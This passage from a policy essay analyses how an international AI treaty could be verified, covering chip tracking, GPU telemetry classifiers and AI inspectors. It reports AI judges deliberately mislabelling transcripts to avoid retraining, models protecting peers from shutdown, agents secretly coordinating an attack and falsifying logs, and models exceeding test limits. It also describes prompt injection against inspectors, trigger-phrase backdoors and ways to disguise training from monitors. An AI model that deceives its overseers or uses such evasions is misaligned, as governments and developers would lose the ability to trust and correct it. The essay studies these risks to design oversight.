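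The parts that copy, hash and compare data are close to products companies already sell, so a first version of those might be ready in months. The sealed room will probably take longer, because both governments would have to attack it in tests before they trusted it with real secrets. The design also doesn't specify which software would interpret what the computers had done, which is the job the parties would most need an AI inspector to do.

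## How well forbidden AI development can be detected

A sealed inspection room can check only the work that a data centre supplies, so inspectors first have to know that the data centre exists. Detection therefore requires both finding undeclared sites and learning what the chips at declared sites are doing. Researchers often address only one of these tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, proposes network taps that would show whether a declared cluster (a group of connected chips) had run any undeclared work, but it does not cover how to find hidden clusters.

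A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever route inspectors watch less well. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden training runs at declared sites but only 20% of secret sites. Unless a secret site is too slow or expensive to build, the state would use one and face a 20% chance of being caught, which is below the one third needed to deter cheating in the payoff example.

### Finding undeclared sites

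Inspectors can start by counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder but would still leave roughly a million chips, about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5% to remain untraced.

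Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. The data centres Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large ones.

New chips are much easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, a hidden stock could not grow, and they would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement, which this tracking would not find. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today.

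Inspectors can find large data centres by the heat they produce, which requires so much cooling equipment that satellites can see it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, supplies 237 megawatts (MW) to its computers and has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI can only guess that Google DeepMind uses the site.

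Smaller sites look much more ordinary. The first three columns of this table come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

| Capacity in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days |
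| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Over 9 months |

Satellites are much better suited to enforcing a loose limit on AI training than a strict one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month, and it would look like a supermarket from above. Other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. A site would need about 100,000 chips to exceed that within a year, and it would draw roughly 100 MW.

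The evidence that satellites can detect data centres as small as 10 MW is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Finding an unknown data centre is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that its search can miss obscure sites below 100 MW, ten times the classifier's limit, and that together these could hold a significant amount of computing power. Scher and Thiergart point out that satellites probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared images could at least show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, as one full of working chips would.

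Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because it draws power steadily while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock, and the world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. At 0.1 MW, a site would blend in with millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone. Inspectors also need the electricity company's help to see its records, and a site that generates its own power won't appear in them.

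*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to follow goods and money. Customs officials could look for a surge in chip imports that a region's declared data centres don't explain, and banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware. However, customs records miss chips made inside the country, and shell companies can hide the buyer. Baker and colleagues also suggest questioning firms that supply data centres with other specialised parts, and comparing each declared building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms full of chips.

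Sensors could detect vibration from cooling equipment, even underground, but only from nearby. They are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

Staff could also reveal a secret site, since it needs engineers, builders and technicians to maintain the cooling, and any of them could talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and awarded $83 million in one case against Merrill Lynch. Money won't help staff who can't reach an inspector, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular interviews in person. The 2025 draft agreement presents whistleblowing as promising because states would probably sign only when fear of AI was widespread.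 That optimism seems plausible for a large company, but less so for a secret site with a small, hand-picked staff.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Public research can't show how much better intelligence agencies would do.

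### What declared chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a site, they can learn a lot from its chips without seeing any code or data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power use, temperature, clock speeds, how busy the chip and its memory are, and how much data enters and leaves. A program collected all nine once a second without measurably slowing the chip.

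Training should look different from inference because it takes more computation. Inference only requires the model to process a piece of text, while training also requires calculating how to change each of the model's internal numbers. This second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. A developer hiding a training run could spread this energy use over a longer period but couldn't avoid it.

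An inspector who saw only a chip's energy use couldn't apply this rule directly, because they wouldn't know how much text the chip had processed. A snapshot of the chip's calculations wouldn't show whether it was training a model either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of inference and similar work, using a standard measure of how much a chip calculates for each piece of data it moves, and 35% fell within the normal range for training. Their classifier therefore uses patterns over time. It calculates 166 statistics from each thirty-second window of readings, and 400 decision trees vote on whether the chip is training a model.

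Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on 1,404 runs across nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It also scored at least 99.4% on undisguised work from a GPU model left out of its training data.

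Undisguised work is easier to classify, so the researchers also spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier in response. The original classifier missed some disguises completely. After learning from examples of a disguise, it caught that one every time, but a real cheater would try something new. The researchers therefore tested it on each family of disguises after training it on the others. It averaged 95.2%, excluding attacks that used inside knowledge of the classifier.

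In the last round, the cheat could examine the classifier's inner workings and design disguises around its weaknesses. Detection of unfamiliar disguises then fell to between 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, in which a developer has in effect stolen the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty, such access could be normal, because a government would want to examine any inspection program before letting it into its data centres.

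Large projects were harder to disguise because chips that train a model together exchange data in distinctive ways. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, though those disguises didn't exploit knowledge of how the classifier works. The experiments used at most eight chips, all made by Nvidia, while the largest training runs use thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect the distinctive traffic to remain at that scale, but they haven't tested it. They also didn't test the classifier against cheats who write their own low-level code for the chips.

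Another experiment suggests that power readings can reveal what kind of model a chip is training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) trained a classifier only on power readings from the training of Llama, Meta's family of language models. The classifier rated the training of Qwen, a different family, as similar. It rated inference and the training of an image model as much less similar, while BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The experiment used a single chip, and nobody tried to fool the classifier. The result is encouraging for a treaty that restricts language models in particular, but a rule that allowed a language model for medicine and banned one for cyberattacks would need other evidence.

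### Readings that nobody can fake

These results would mean little if the owner of the chips could alter the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that somebody with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings on current GPUs. This may not matter when a cloud company monitors its customers, who don't control the hardware, but a government that runs its own data centre has full control of its host computers.

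Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their system needs protected hardware. The readings must come from a part of the chip that the owner can't change, and the chip must sign them so that nobody can substitute old or invented ones on the way to the inspector. The owner must also be unable to replace the classifier with one that approves everything. Existing security features don't fully meet these needs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on current GPUs doesn't cover work shared between several chips, such as any large training run, though Nvidia has suggested that its next generation will.

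Inspectors could instead measure the chips from outside. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a smart plug and found that, for some disguised workloads, the parts other than the GPU used 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for undisguised AI and scientific work. The GPU's own readings did not show this difference. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that will add a thermal camera, microphones, and magnetic and current sensors. Nobody knows yet how well these will work in a noisy hall with thousands of chips.

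Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted hardware. Their verifier sends the chip a fresh puzzle and times the answer. Some puzzles are large multiplications like those in AI work, and others must be solved one step at a time, so extra chips don't help. If answers take too long on average, the chip may be busy with something else, or the owner may have sent the puzzles to another machine. Monfared and colleagues present the timings as indicators, not proof. The method could help inspectors check that a supposedly idle chip is idle, but it can't show what a busy chip is doing, and solving the puzzles uses considerable power.

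Experts disagree widely about how soon hardware could be secure enough for rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It suggests power meters that detect tampering as one addition to existing data centres, but notes that these couldn't show what was being computed.

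### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can sample workloads at random, just as they can sample chips. Suppose that 0.1% of a data centre's workloads break the rule, and that a check always recognises a violation. If inspectors check 3,000 workloads, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The total number of workloads hardly affects this chance, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion workloads as for a million.

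Imperfect checks still work, but inspectors need more of them. Suppose one workload in 1,000 broke the rule and each check recognised only 43% of violations, as with the best disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's test. Then 3,000 checks would have about a 72% chance of catching at least one violation, and inspectors would need about 7,000 for a 95% chance. Rare violations are a bigger problem. If only one workload in 100,000 broke the rule, even 3,000 perfect checks would have just a 3% chance of finding one.

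A forbidden training run might be a single job among millions, so inspectors should sample computing time instead of jobs. If the run used 5% of a site's computing time, 60 perfect checks of randomly chosen moments on randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of finding it. A cheat could lower the odds by using a smaller share of the computing time, but the run would then take longer. Inspectors can sample only work they know has taken place, so the designs for checking secret data begin with taps that record everything a cluster sends and receives.

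### When most alarms are false

Tests for rare violations also raise false alarms about honest sites. Suppose a treaty lets 1,000 sites run finished models but not train new ones, and two of them cheat. Inspectors test every site once, with a 98.9% chance of catching each cheat and a 3.06% chance of flagging each honest site. On average, they catch both cheats (2 × 0.989 ≈ 2) and wrongly flag 31 honest sites (998 × 0.0306 ≈ 31), so only about one alarm in 16 is real.

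This is consistent with the classifier's 98.2% accuracy because training was common in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. It made up 62% of the runs, so most alarms were correct. When almost everyone is honest, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than there are cheats.

Testing each site more than once can fix much of this if the tests' errors are independent. The table shows the average results when inspectors test all 1,000 sites three times and raise an alarm only if enough tests agree. The third column uses the 43% detection rate.

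| Tests that must flag the site | Ordinary cheats caught, out of 2 | Best-disguised cheats caught, out of 2 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.98 | 0.86 | 30.5 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.93 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Requiring two of the three tests removes about nine in ten of the false alarms and lets few additional cheats escape. Requiring all three removes nearly all the false alarms, but a well-disguised cheat almost always escapes. Deciding how many false alarms to accept to catch one more cheat is partly a value judgment.

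Running the same classifier three times wouldn't give these results. If an honest laboratory runs an unusual simulation that looks like training, the classifier will probably mistake it for training every time. A separate power meter, a repeat of the declared work in a sealed room, or an interview with the staff would be more useful, because each is likely to fail for different reasons.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. The 3.06% figure is for thirty-second windows of readings, and a day has 2,880 of them. If inspectors treated every flagged window as an alarm, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 alarms a day. They would have to look at much longer patterns instead. This should be possible for large training runs, which last for weeks, but Rahman and Tajdari didn't measure how often their classifier would wrongly flag a compliant site over a whole month.

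Too many false alarms can also help a cheat directly. One commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the post that presents Cankaya's design, worried that AI inspectors would flag so much innocent work that a cheat could persuade everyone to ignore them. (They would also carry a political cost, since each one looks like an accusation.)

*Auditor in a box* (2026), which presents the prototype with jointly signed plans, proposes letting a site appeal an alarm by submitting evidence to the sealed system, where the model would judge the case again. A site that gets a false alarm usually has evidence that would clear it, while a guilty site would have no honest evidence to submit. The post argues that inspectors could then use a more sensitive test, because false alarms would be easier to clear. That seems right if appeals are quick, although a guilty site could invent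 evidence or use the appeal to gain time. Sorting chat messages, as the prototype does, is also much easier than recognising a disguised attempt to train a model.

### What compute cannot show

Even with a perfect record of every chip, inspectors would miss some dangerous work. They watch chips because advanced AI has needed many of them, and because chips are easier to find than ideas. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. But this trend shows only how much computing today's methods need.

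Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. If they halved it every year, a model that now takes 100,000 chips would take 10,000 after a little over three years, near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and 1,000 after less than seven. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a treaty because small secret sites are harder to find, whereas inspectors can keep track of chips they already know about however few a dangerous model takes. Training methods that need less communication between sites would add to the problem, because a developer could spread the work across several small buildings.

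Research that produces better algorithms may need very little computing. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new methods needed less computing than eight H100s provide, and eight H100s use about as much power as a few electric kettles. The 2025 draft agreement sets a very strict limit, monitoring clusters above the capacity of 16 H100s, but a project with eight would still fall below it.

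At declared sites, the purpose of the work matters more than its quantity. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing a model's total training compute, or the share of chips used for training, does little to show whether a developer is following more detailed rules. The amount can sometimes expose a false claim. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be suspicious if an AI company claims to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations. But many permitted projects use about as much computing as forbidden ones.

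Research that AI models do themselves is the hardest to detect. Suppose a treaty bans large training runs but lets companies use the models they already have. A company could set thousands of copies to work on a better training method, and its chips would be running inference, as they would if the models were preparing tax returns. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could correctly report no training. An inspector would have to read what the models write to tell the difference. Choussat and Khoja would let human inspectors do that. An AI inspector could do it in a sealed room, but it would have to judge what the research means instead of measuring what the chips do.

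## Whether rivals could rely on an AI inspector

A sealed room lets both governments confirm that the model they approved read the evidence and produced the verdict, but they still can't be sure the verdict is right. The model might make a mistake. The inspected state might manipulate it through the files it reads, or its maker might have trained it to favour one side. It might also have acquired its own aims in training and give whatever verdict serves them.

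How much these failures weaken deterrence depends on whether the cheating government knows about them. Suppose a sound inspector catches 70% of secret projects, but there is a 40% chance that something is wrong with it and it catches none. A government that doesn't know whether the inspector works then faces a 42% chance of being caught (0.6 × 0.7), which is still above the one third needed to deter cheating in the payoff example. But a government that has found a way to fool the inspector knows that its own risk is close to zero.

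| Failure | What happens | Would a cheating state know in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The model misses or misreads evidence | Rarely |
| Manipulation | Text in the files changes the verdict | Yes, if it has tried the text on a copy of the model |
| Hidden loyalty | The model's training makes it clear one side's sites | Yes, if the maker works for that state |
| Aims of its own | The model's preferences change the verdict | Only if it has studied the model closely |

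### Honest error

AI can search far more records than people can, but it can also overlook whole sets of them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search led Anthropic to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic found that set in August, while collecting files for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

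Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million (2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is a good sign that AI can handle the volume, but four incidents are a small test. A search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

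A more intelligent inspector wouldn't solve this, because it still couldn't judge files it never receives. It may also misjudge the files it does receive if, for example, it has no information about how the data centre's software assigns work to chips. At a friendly company, a human auditor could study the whole system, choose questions for the AI to answer each week, and return periodically to make sure the AI still receives the real records. A government that refuses foreign inspectors would presumably refuse this auditor too. The other side would then have to rely on chip counts and network taps to show that the records were complete.

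Narrow questions are also safer than broad ones. When Rowstron asked the auditor six simple questions about the project's own code, such as whether any file used a particular software library, every answer was right. For broad questions, the verifier wrote a full conclusion based on many true-or-false answers, and Rowstron warns against relying on the one-word summary at the end. A treaty that released a single word per inspection would leave people with nothing else to read. (Rowstron also didn't check every verdict by hand.)

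### Evidence written to fool the inspector

A language model receives its instructions and its evidence in the same form, as text. An attacker can therefore put instructions in the evidence, for example by telling the inspector in a code comment to ignore violations. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Rowstron accepts that an auditor can't avoid such text, because it has to read the files to judge them, and that a cheat might get a clean report this way.

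Treaty inspection is close to the worst case for defending against this attack. Someone attacking a public chatbot usually has to experiment on a live service, where the owner may notice failed attempts and block the user. An inspected state would have an exact copy of the inspector, because it would be unlikely to admit a model it couldn't examine. It could practise in private for months and then use whatever worked best. It would also control the surrounding files, so it could invent a project history to make the planted text look natural. If the inspector cleared the site, no outsider would see the planted text or the invented history.

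Keeping the model secret would prevent the practice, but then the inspected state couldn't check it for a hidden loyalty to the rival. The proposed defences are all meant to avoid this dilemma.

The designers of the jointly signed prototype suggest that the two sides approve several models and have a trusted source of randomness pick one at the start of each inspection. Text that fools one model may well fail on another. Suppose the sides approve five models, the planted text fools three of them, and the other two would catch the violation. One inspection then misses the violation 60% of the time, but twelve monthly inspections would all miss it only 0.2% of the time (0.6¹²). But the inspected state has copies of all five models and can keep practising until it fools every one. Fooling all five is harder than fooling one, though perhaps not much harder if the models learned from similar data.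 Some developers also train their models on other models' answers, which could spread the same blind spots.

The two sides could instead run all five models every time and investigate whenever any of them flagged a site. This would take five times as much computing. If each model wrongly flagged 1% of honest sites and their mistakes were independent, the five together would wrongly flag about 5%.

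Another suggestion is for each side to put its own secret filter in front of the model to look for planted instructions. This seems the best defence against a state practising its attacks, since it can't rehearse against a program it has never seen. However, each side would have to let its rival's secret program read its secret files. The designers would restrict the filter to reading files and sending out very little, but small leaks would still add up, so the treaty would need a tight limit on alarms.

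Filters would also work poorly at an AI company, where ordinary files are full of instructions to models. Some may be collections of prompt injections that engineers use for testing. A filter would have to distinguish these from real attacks on the inspector and would probably raise many false alarms.

### A signed record of the attack

Rowstron relies mainly on deterrence. A cheat may get a clean report, but the hashed files and signed audit record preserve evidence of the attack. The verifier can also ask the auditor to search for suspicious instructions. If the prover leaves a file out of the search results and the auditor later opens it, the auditor can detect the omission and stop the audit.

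That could be enough between companies, because a court can order one of them to open its records, but no court could force a nuclear power to do so. Only the prover can decrypt the full log, so the attacker also controls the best evidence of the attack. If the attack works, the verifier has no particular reason to ask for that evidence.

A treaty could make the record more useful by requiring each state to keep its files and let newer models re-examine a random sample in the sealed room a year or two later. A state couldn't have tested its planted text against a model that didn't exist at the time. Late discovery wouldn't stop a project that had already succeeded, but it might discourage cheating by a government that expected to need the treaty for many years.

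### Appeals against false alarms

In the prototype's appeals process, a site that the inspector flags has a limited time to clear itself. It can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo that caused the alarm, and run the check again. Or it can propose another question whose answer would explain the alarm, for example by showing that a suspicious name belongs to an internal product.

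A guilty site could abuse the appeals process by submitting one small change after another until the alarm stopped. The designers would therefore log every appeal, successful or not, in a ledger that nobody can edit. An honest site's entries should show an occasional correction, while a site probing the inspector would have many rejected appeals.

The ledger could itself leak secrets, because the model adds a few words describing each accepted appeal. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 78 bits, almost as much as a 40-question session in Rowstron's system. Having the model choose from a short list of standard reasons would mostly fix this.

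The assumption that a wrongly flagged site can produce evidence to clear itself is reasonable when the dispute is about a fact. It is weaker if a treaty permits safety research but bans work that makes models more capable, because the same experiment can do both and no document may settle whether it was allowed. Appeals also correct only false alarms, because when an inspector wrongly clears a site, the only party that knows about the mistake benefits from it.

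### A loyalty planted by the maker

A developer could train a model to inspect honestly unless a certain phrase appeared in the files, in which case it would clear the site regardless of what else it found. Attestation would confirm that the approved model was running, but would not reveal that this model contained a backdoor. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the backdoor, because if the trigger were ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10⁴⁷ possible phrases to try.

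Publishing the model lets both sides look at its billions of internal numbers, but nobody can read them as they would read a program, so no expert could honestly certify today that a rival's model has no hidden loyalty. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the Anthropic team studying the inner workings of neural networks has shifted from trying to understand them completely to work that can improve safety sooner. The team's tools for turning a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team considers them not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

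The two governments could do without that certificate if each supplied its own model. At an American site, the American and Chinese models would both read the evidence, and an alarm from either would start an investigation. An American company might have trained its model to protect American sites, but it would have had much less chance to do the same to the Chinese model. The main risk would then be that the Chinese model flags compliant American sites. These false accusations would be easier to deal with than missed violations, because the accused site would have a strong incentive to answer them and could do so through an appeals process.

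This arrangement still requires each government to have a model good enough for the job and to protect that model's training from the other's spies.

### Whether models report on other models honestly

A model can also give false verdicts that nobody planned. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* with a task much like an inspector's. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts and asked whether the Claude model in each had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with an experiment meant to distress AI systems or to maintain a programme of mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

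The judge's instructions also said that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to behave this way. Many Claude judges then gave the wrong label. In some cases, they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the model had refused, and explained that a truthful label would lead developers to train away good behaviour. The table shows how often two of the Claude judges gave the wrong label, out of 90 attempts in each condition.

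| What the judge was told | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" will discourage such refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" will discourage such refusals | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| As in the top row, with a strict definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| As in the top row, with permission to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The transcripts and the right answer were the same throughout, so the stated consequences must have caused much of the difference between the top two rows. The remedies in the lower rows helped, but they often replaced a wrong answer with no answer. Under the strict definition, Mythos Preview gave no usable label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it refused, and was right only about 18% of the time. Opus 4.8 was right 92.2% of the time. Given the loose definition and permission to decline, most Claude judges declined and none gave the right label.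 An inspector that behaved like this would report "undecided" at many sites, and people would have to judge those sites themselves.

With the same instructions as in the top row, judges from four other developers were wrong between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time. These results don't show that other companies' models are more honest, because Lynch and colleagues chose the transcripts to touch on values that Claude models often defend. The other models might do worse on cases that touched their own values.

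If an AI inspector reported a treaty violation, a government might close a data centre or delete a model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight American and Chinese models tested acted to protect other models in some runs, although nobody had given them that goal. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI graders raised the scores of weaker models to keep them from being shut down. Some cheated only when they thought nobody was watching. If models from both countries share this tendency, a government can't avoid it by supplying its own inspector.

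Leaving the consequences out of the inspector's instructions would help only partly. Mythos Preview was still wrong 27.8% of the time when its instructions mentioned no consequences. A model able to understand AI research could probably also work out what a treaty inspection was for. The inspected state could also tell the model the consequences, by leaving a memo in the files saying that finding a violation would lead to the deletion of every model on the site. The memo might be true, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss it because it would contain none.

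Direct questions may expose some dishonesty. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models made no secret changes in 200 runs. In one run, Gemini reported that the work had finished normally, then admitted the change when a manager asked specific questions about it. An inspection could end with a fixed question about whether the model had left anything out.

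### What AI agents did in 2026

Simulations can mislead, but AI agents also exceeded their instructions on real systems in 2026. In the largest known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many had started looking for ways to cheat after OpenAI unintentionally gave them impossible tasks.

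That last detail is mildly encouraging for inspection, because an inspector that can answer "undecided" always has an honest way to end a task it can't complete. The agents in the security test had no such option.

The agents also learned to falsify the logs of their own actions, which is more worrying for a treaty. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An inspector that read an AI company's logs might therefore be reading false records that the company itself believed. Hashes would not help, because they show only that a log hasn't changed since it was hashed, and a log that was false from the start would pass. Network taps would be more useful, since they capture what the chips sent instead of what an agent wrote about it. Such agents might also break a treaty without their government's knowledge, and the threat of sanctions might not deter them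 as it does a government.

METR's investigators faced an inspector's problem, with over a thousand very long transcripts and too little time, so they gave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

Other cases were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions and submitting forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, but Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test of Claude Mythos 5 that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. The model went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

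The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own search differed from OpenAI's in important ways. Anthropic reports that its models kept to their assigned exercise, never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, and sometimes tried to stop. But Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

These incidents show that the leading developers can't yet guarantee that their models will stay within their instructions. A government would want that guarantee about an AI inspector, which its rival may have built. But none of these agents was an inspector, and nearly all were doing security exercises that called for breaking into something, so the incidents don't show how often a model would falsify a treaty verdict.

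### Strong enough to catch a cheat, weak enough to be safe

Yudkowsky's demand that the inspecting AI be safe because it is weak is hardest to meet when a cheating state also uses AI. The state could have its newest model write a false project history, while the inspector might be an older model that both sides had spent a year approving. The inspector might need to be nearly as capable as the newer model to detect the deception.

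The inspector has some advantages that don't require intelligence. Ordinary programs can count chips and compare hashes, and Anthropic's first scan removed 98% of the transcripts before Claude read any. The inspector needs to find only one contradiction in a story that the cheat has to keep consistent through every random check. If the treaty works, it also slows the growth of the AI the inspector has to catch. These advantages matter most for rules about the amount of computing and less for rules about the purpose of research, where the inspector has to understand the work.

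Even a capable inspector is much less dangerous to the outside world if it has narrow outputs, no memory and few tools. Rowstron's auditor, for example, erases everything after each session, so one session can't influence the next. Without internet access or the ability to run commands, an inspector couldn't do what the agents did in 2026. But developers had meant to isolate some of those agents too. OpenAI's agents found a shared service that carried their messages, and a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's agents to the internet in tests that were supposed to be offline. The sealed room would have to contain the inspector even if the software was misconfigured.

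None of these limits ensures that the inspector's verdict is true. The worst thing an inspector could do is clear a project that goes on to build a dangerous AI, and it could do that with a one-word verdict. Erasing its memory wouldn't prevent this, because copies of the same model can make the same choice without communicating. Lynch and colleagues' judges each worked alone, and most of the Claude judges still erred in the same direction.

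Secrecy also makes the inspector harder to supervise. A company that suspects its own model can read what the model wrote while reasoning, but the verifier never sees the inspector's reasoning. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A tool that read the inspector's internal activity could run inside the sealed room and send out only a warning. This would be a good use for such tools once they are more reliable.

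The two sides could test the inspector by mixing known violations into its normal work. An inspector that missed 3% of violations would have about a 5% chance of catching all 100 violations in such a test. The tests would have to look exactly like real inspections, since some models behave better when there are signs that people are watching. They would also reveal little about an attack that a state was saving for its own secret project.

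Governments could use an AI inspector before anyone has shown that it is honest, provided they treat its reports of violations differently from its findings of compliance. People can check a reported violation for themselves. A finding of compliance should count for much less when the inspected state has been free to study the model, and a government would be unwise to stake its security on one unless chip counts, network taps and intelligence also supported it.

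## Whether detection would stop a race

A correct report of a violation can help stop a race only if people act on it. They have to work out who is responsible, agree that the rule was broken, and stop the project before it succeeds. If they are too slow or too divided, the race will continue even if the monitoring is excellent.

### Adding the response to the payoff example

The payoff example so far assumes that the race resumes as soon as the inspector catches a cheat, and that honest sides never suffer from false alarms. To drop those assumptions, let r be the chance that the other side responds to a detected violation in time, and q the chance that a false alarm ends the deal.

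A cheat now gets 1 only if the inspector finds the project and the other side answers in time, which happens with probability p × r. Otherwise the cheat gets 4, so cheating averages 4 − 3pr. A side that holds back gets 3 if the deal survives and 1 if a false alarm ends it, which averages 3 − 2q. Restraint is therefore better only if:

p × r > (1 + 2q)/3

When r is 1 and q is 0, this is the original condition that p must exceed one third. The table uses some other invented values.

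| Detection (p) | Timely response (r) | False alarm ends the deal (q) | p × r | Needed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0% | 27% | 33% | Cheating |
| 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% | 33% | Restraint |
| 50% | 80% | 15% | 40% | 43% | Cheating |
| 90% | 80% | 15% | 72% | 43% | Restraint |

In the first row, the inspector catches nine in ten secret projects, but cheating is still worthwhile. Even a perfect inspector would only raise p × r to 30%, which is too low to deter cheating. In the second row, the inspector misses half of all projects, but the response is reliable enough to deter cheating. An AI inspector could still help in the first row if it raised r, for example by finding projects months earlier than people would.

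False alarms can do as much damage as missed violations. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored sites, a single test produced about 30 false alarms, and requiring two of three tests to agree cut this to about 2.7. Suppose each false alarm had a 5% chance of ending the deal. With the single test, q would be about 79%, and restraint would require p × r to exceed 86%. With the stricter rule, q would be about 13%, and p × r would have to exceed 42%. A high q also makes a deal harder to reach, because both sides will sign only if s + c + 2q is less than 2.

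### Who is responsible

A forbidden training run could be the work of a government, a company acting without its government's knowledge, or even AI agents acting without their company's knowledge. The right response depends on who is responsible. If a company broke the rule, its government could probably stop it fastest, and sanctions against that government might only delay its help. But a guilty government would also blame a company and ask for time to investigate.

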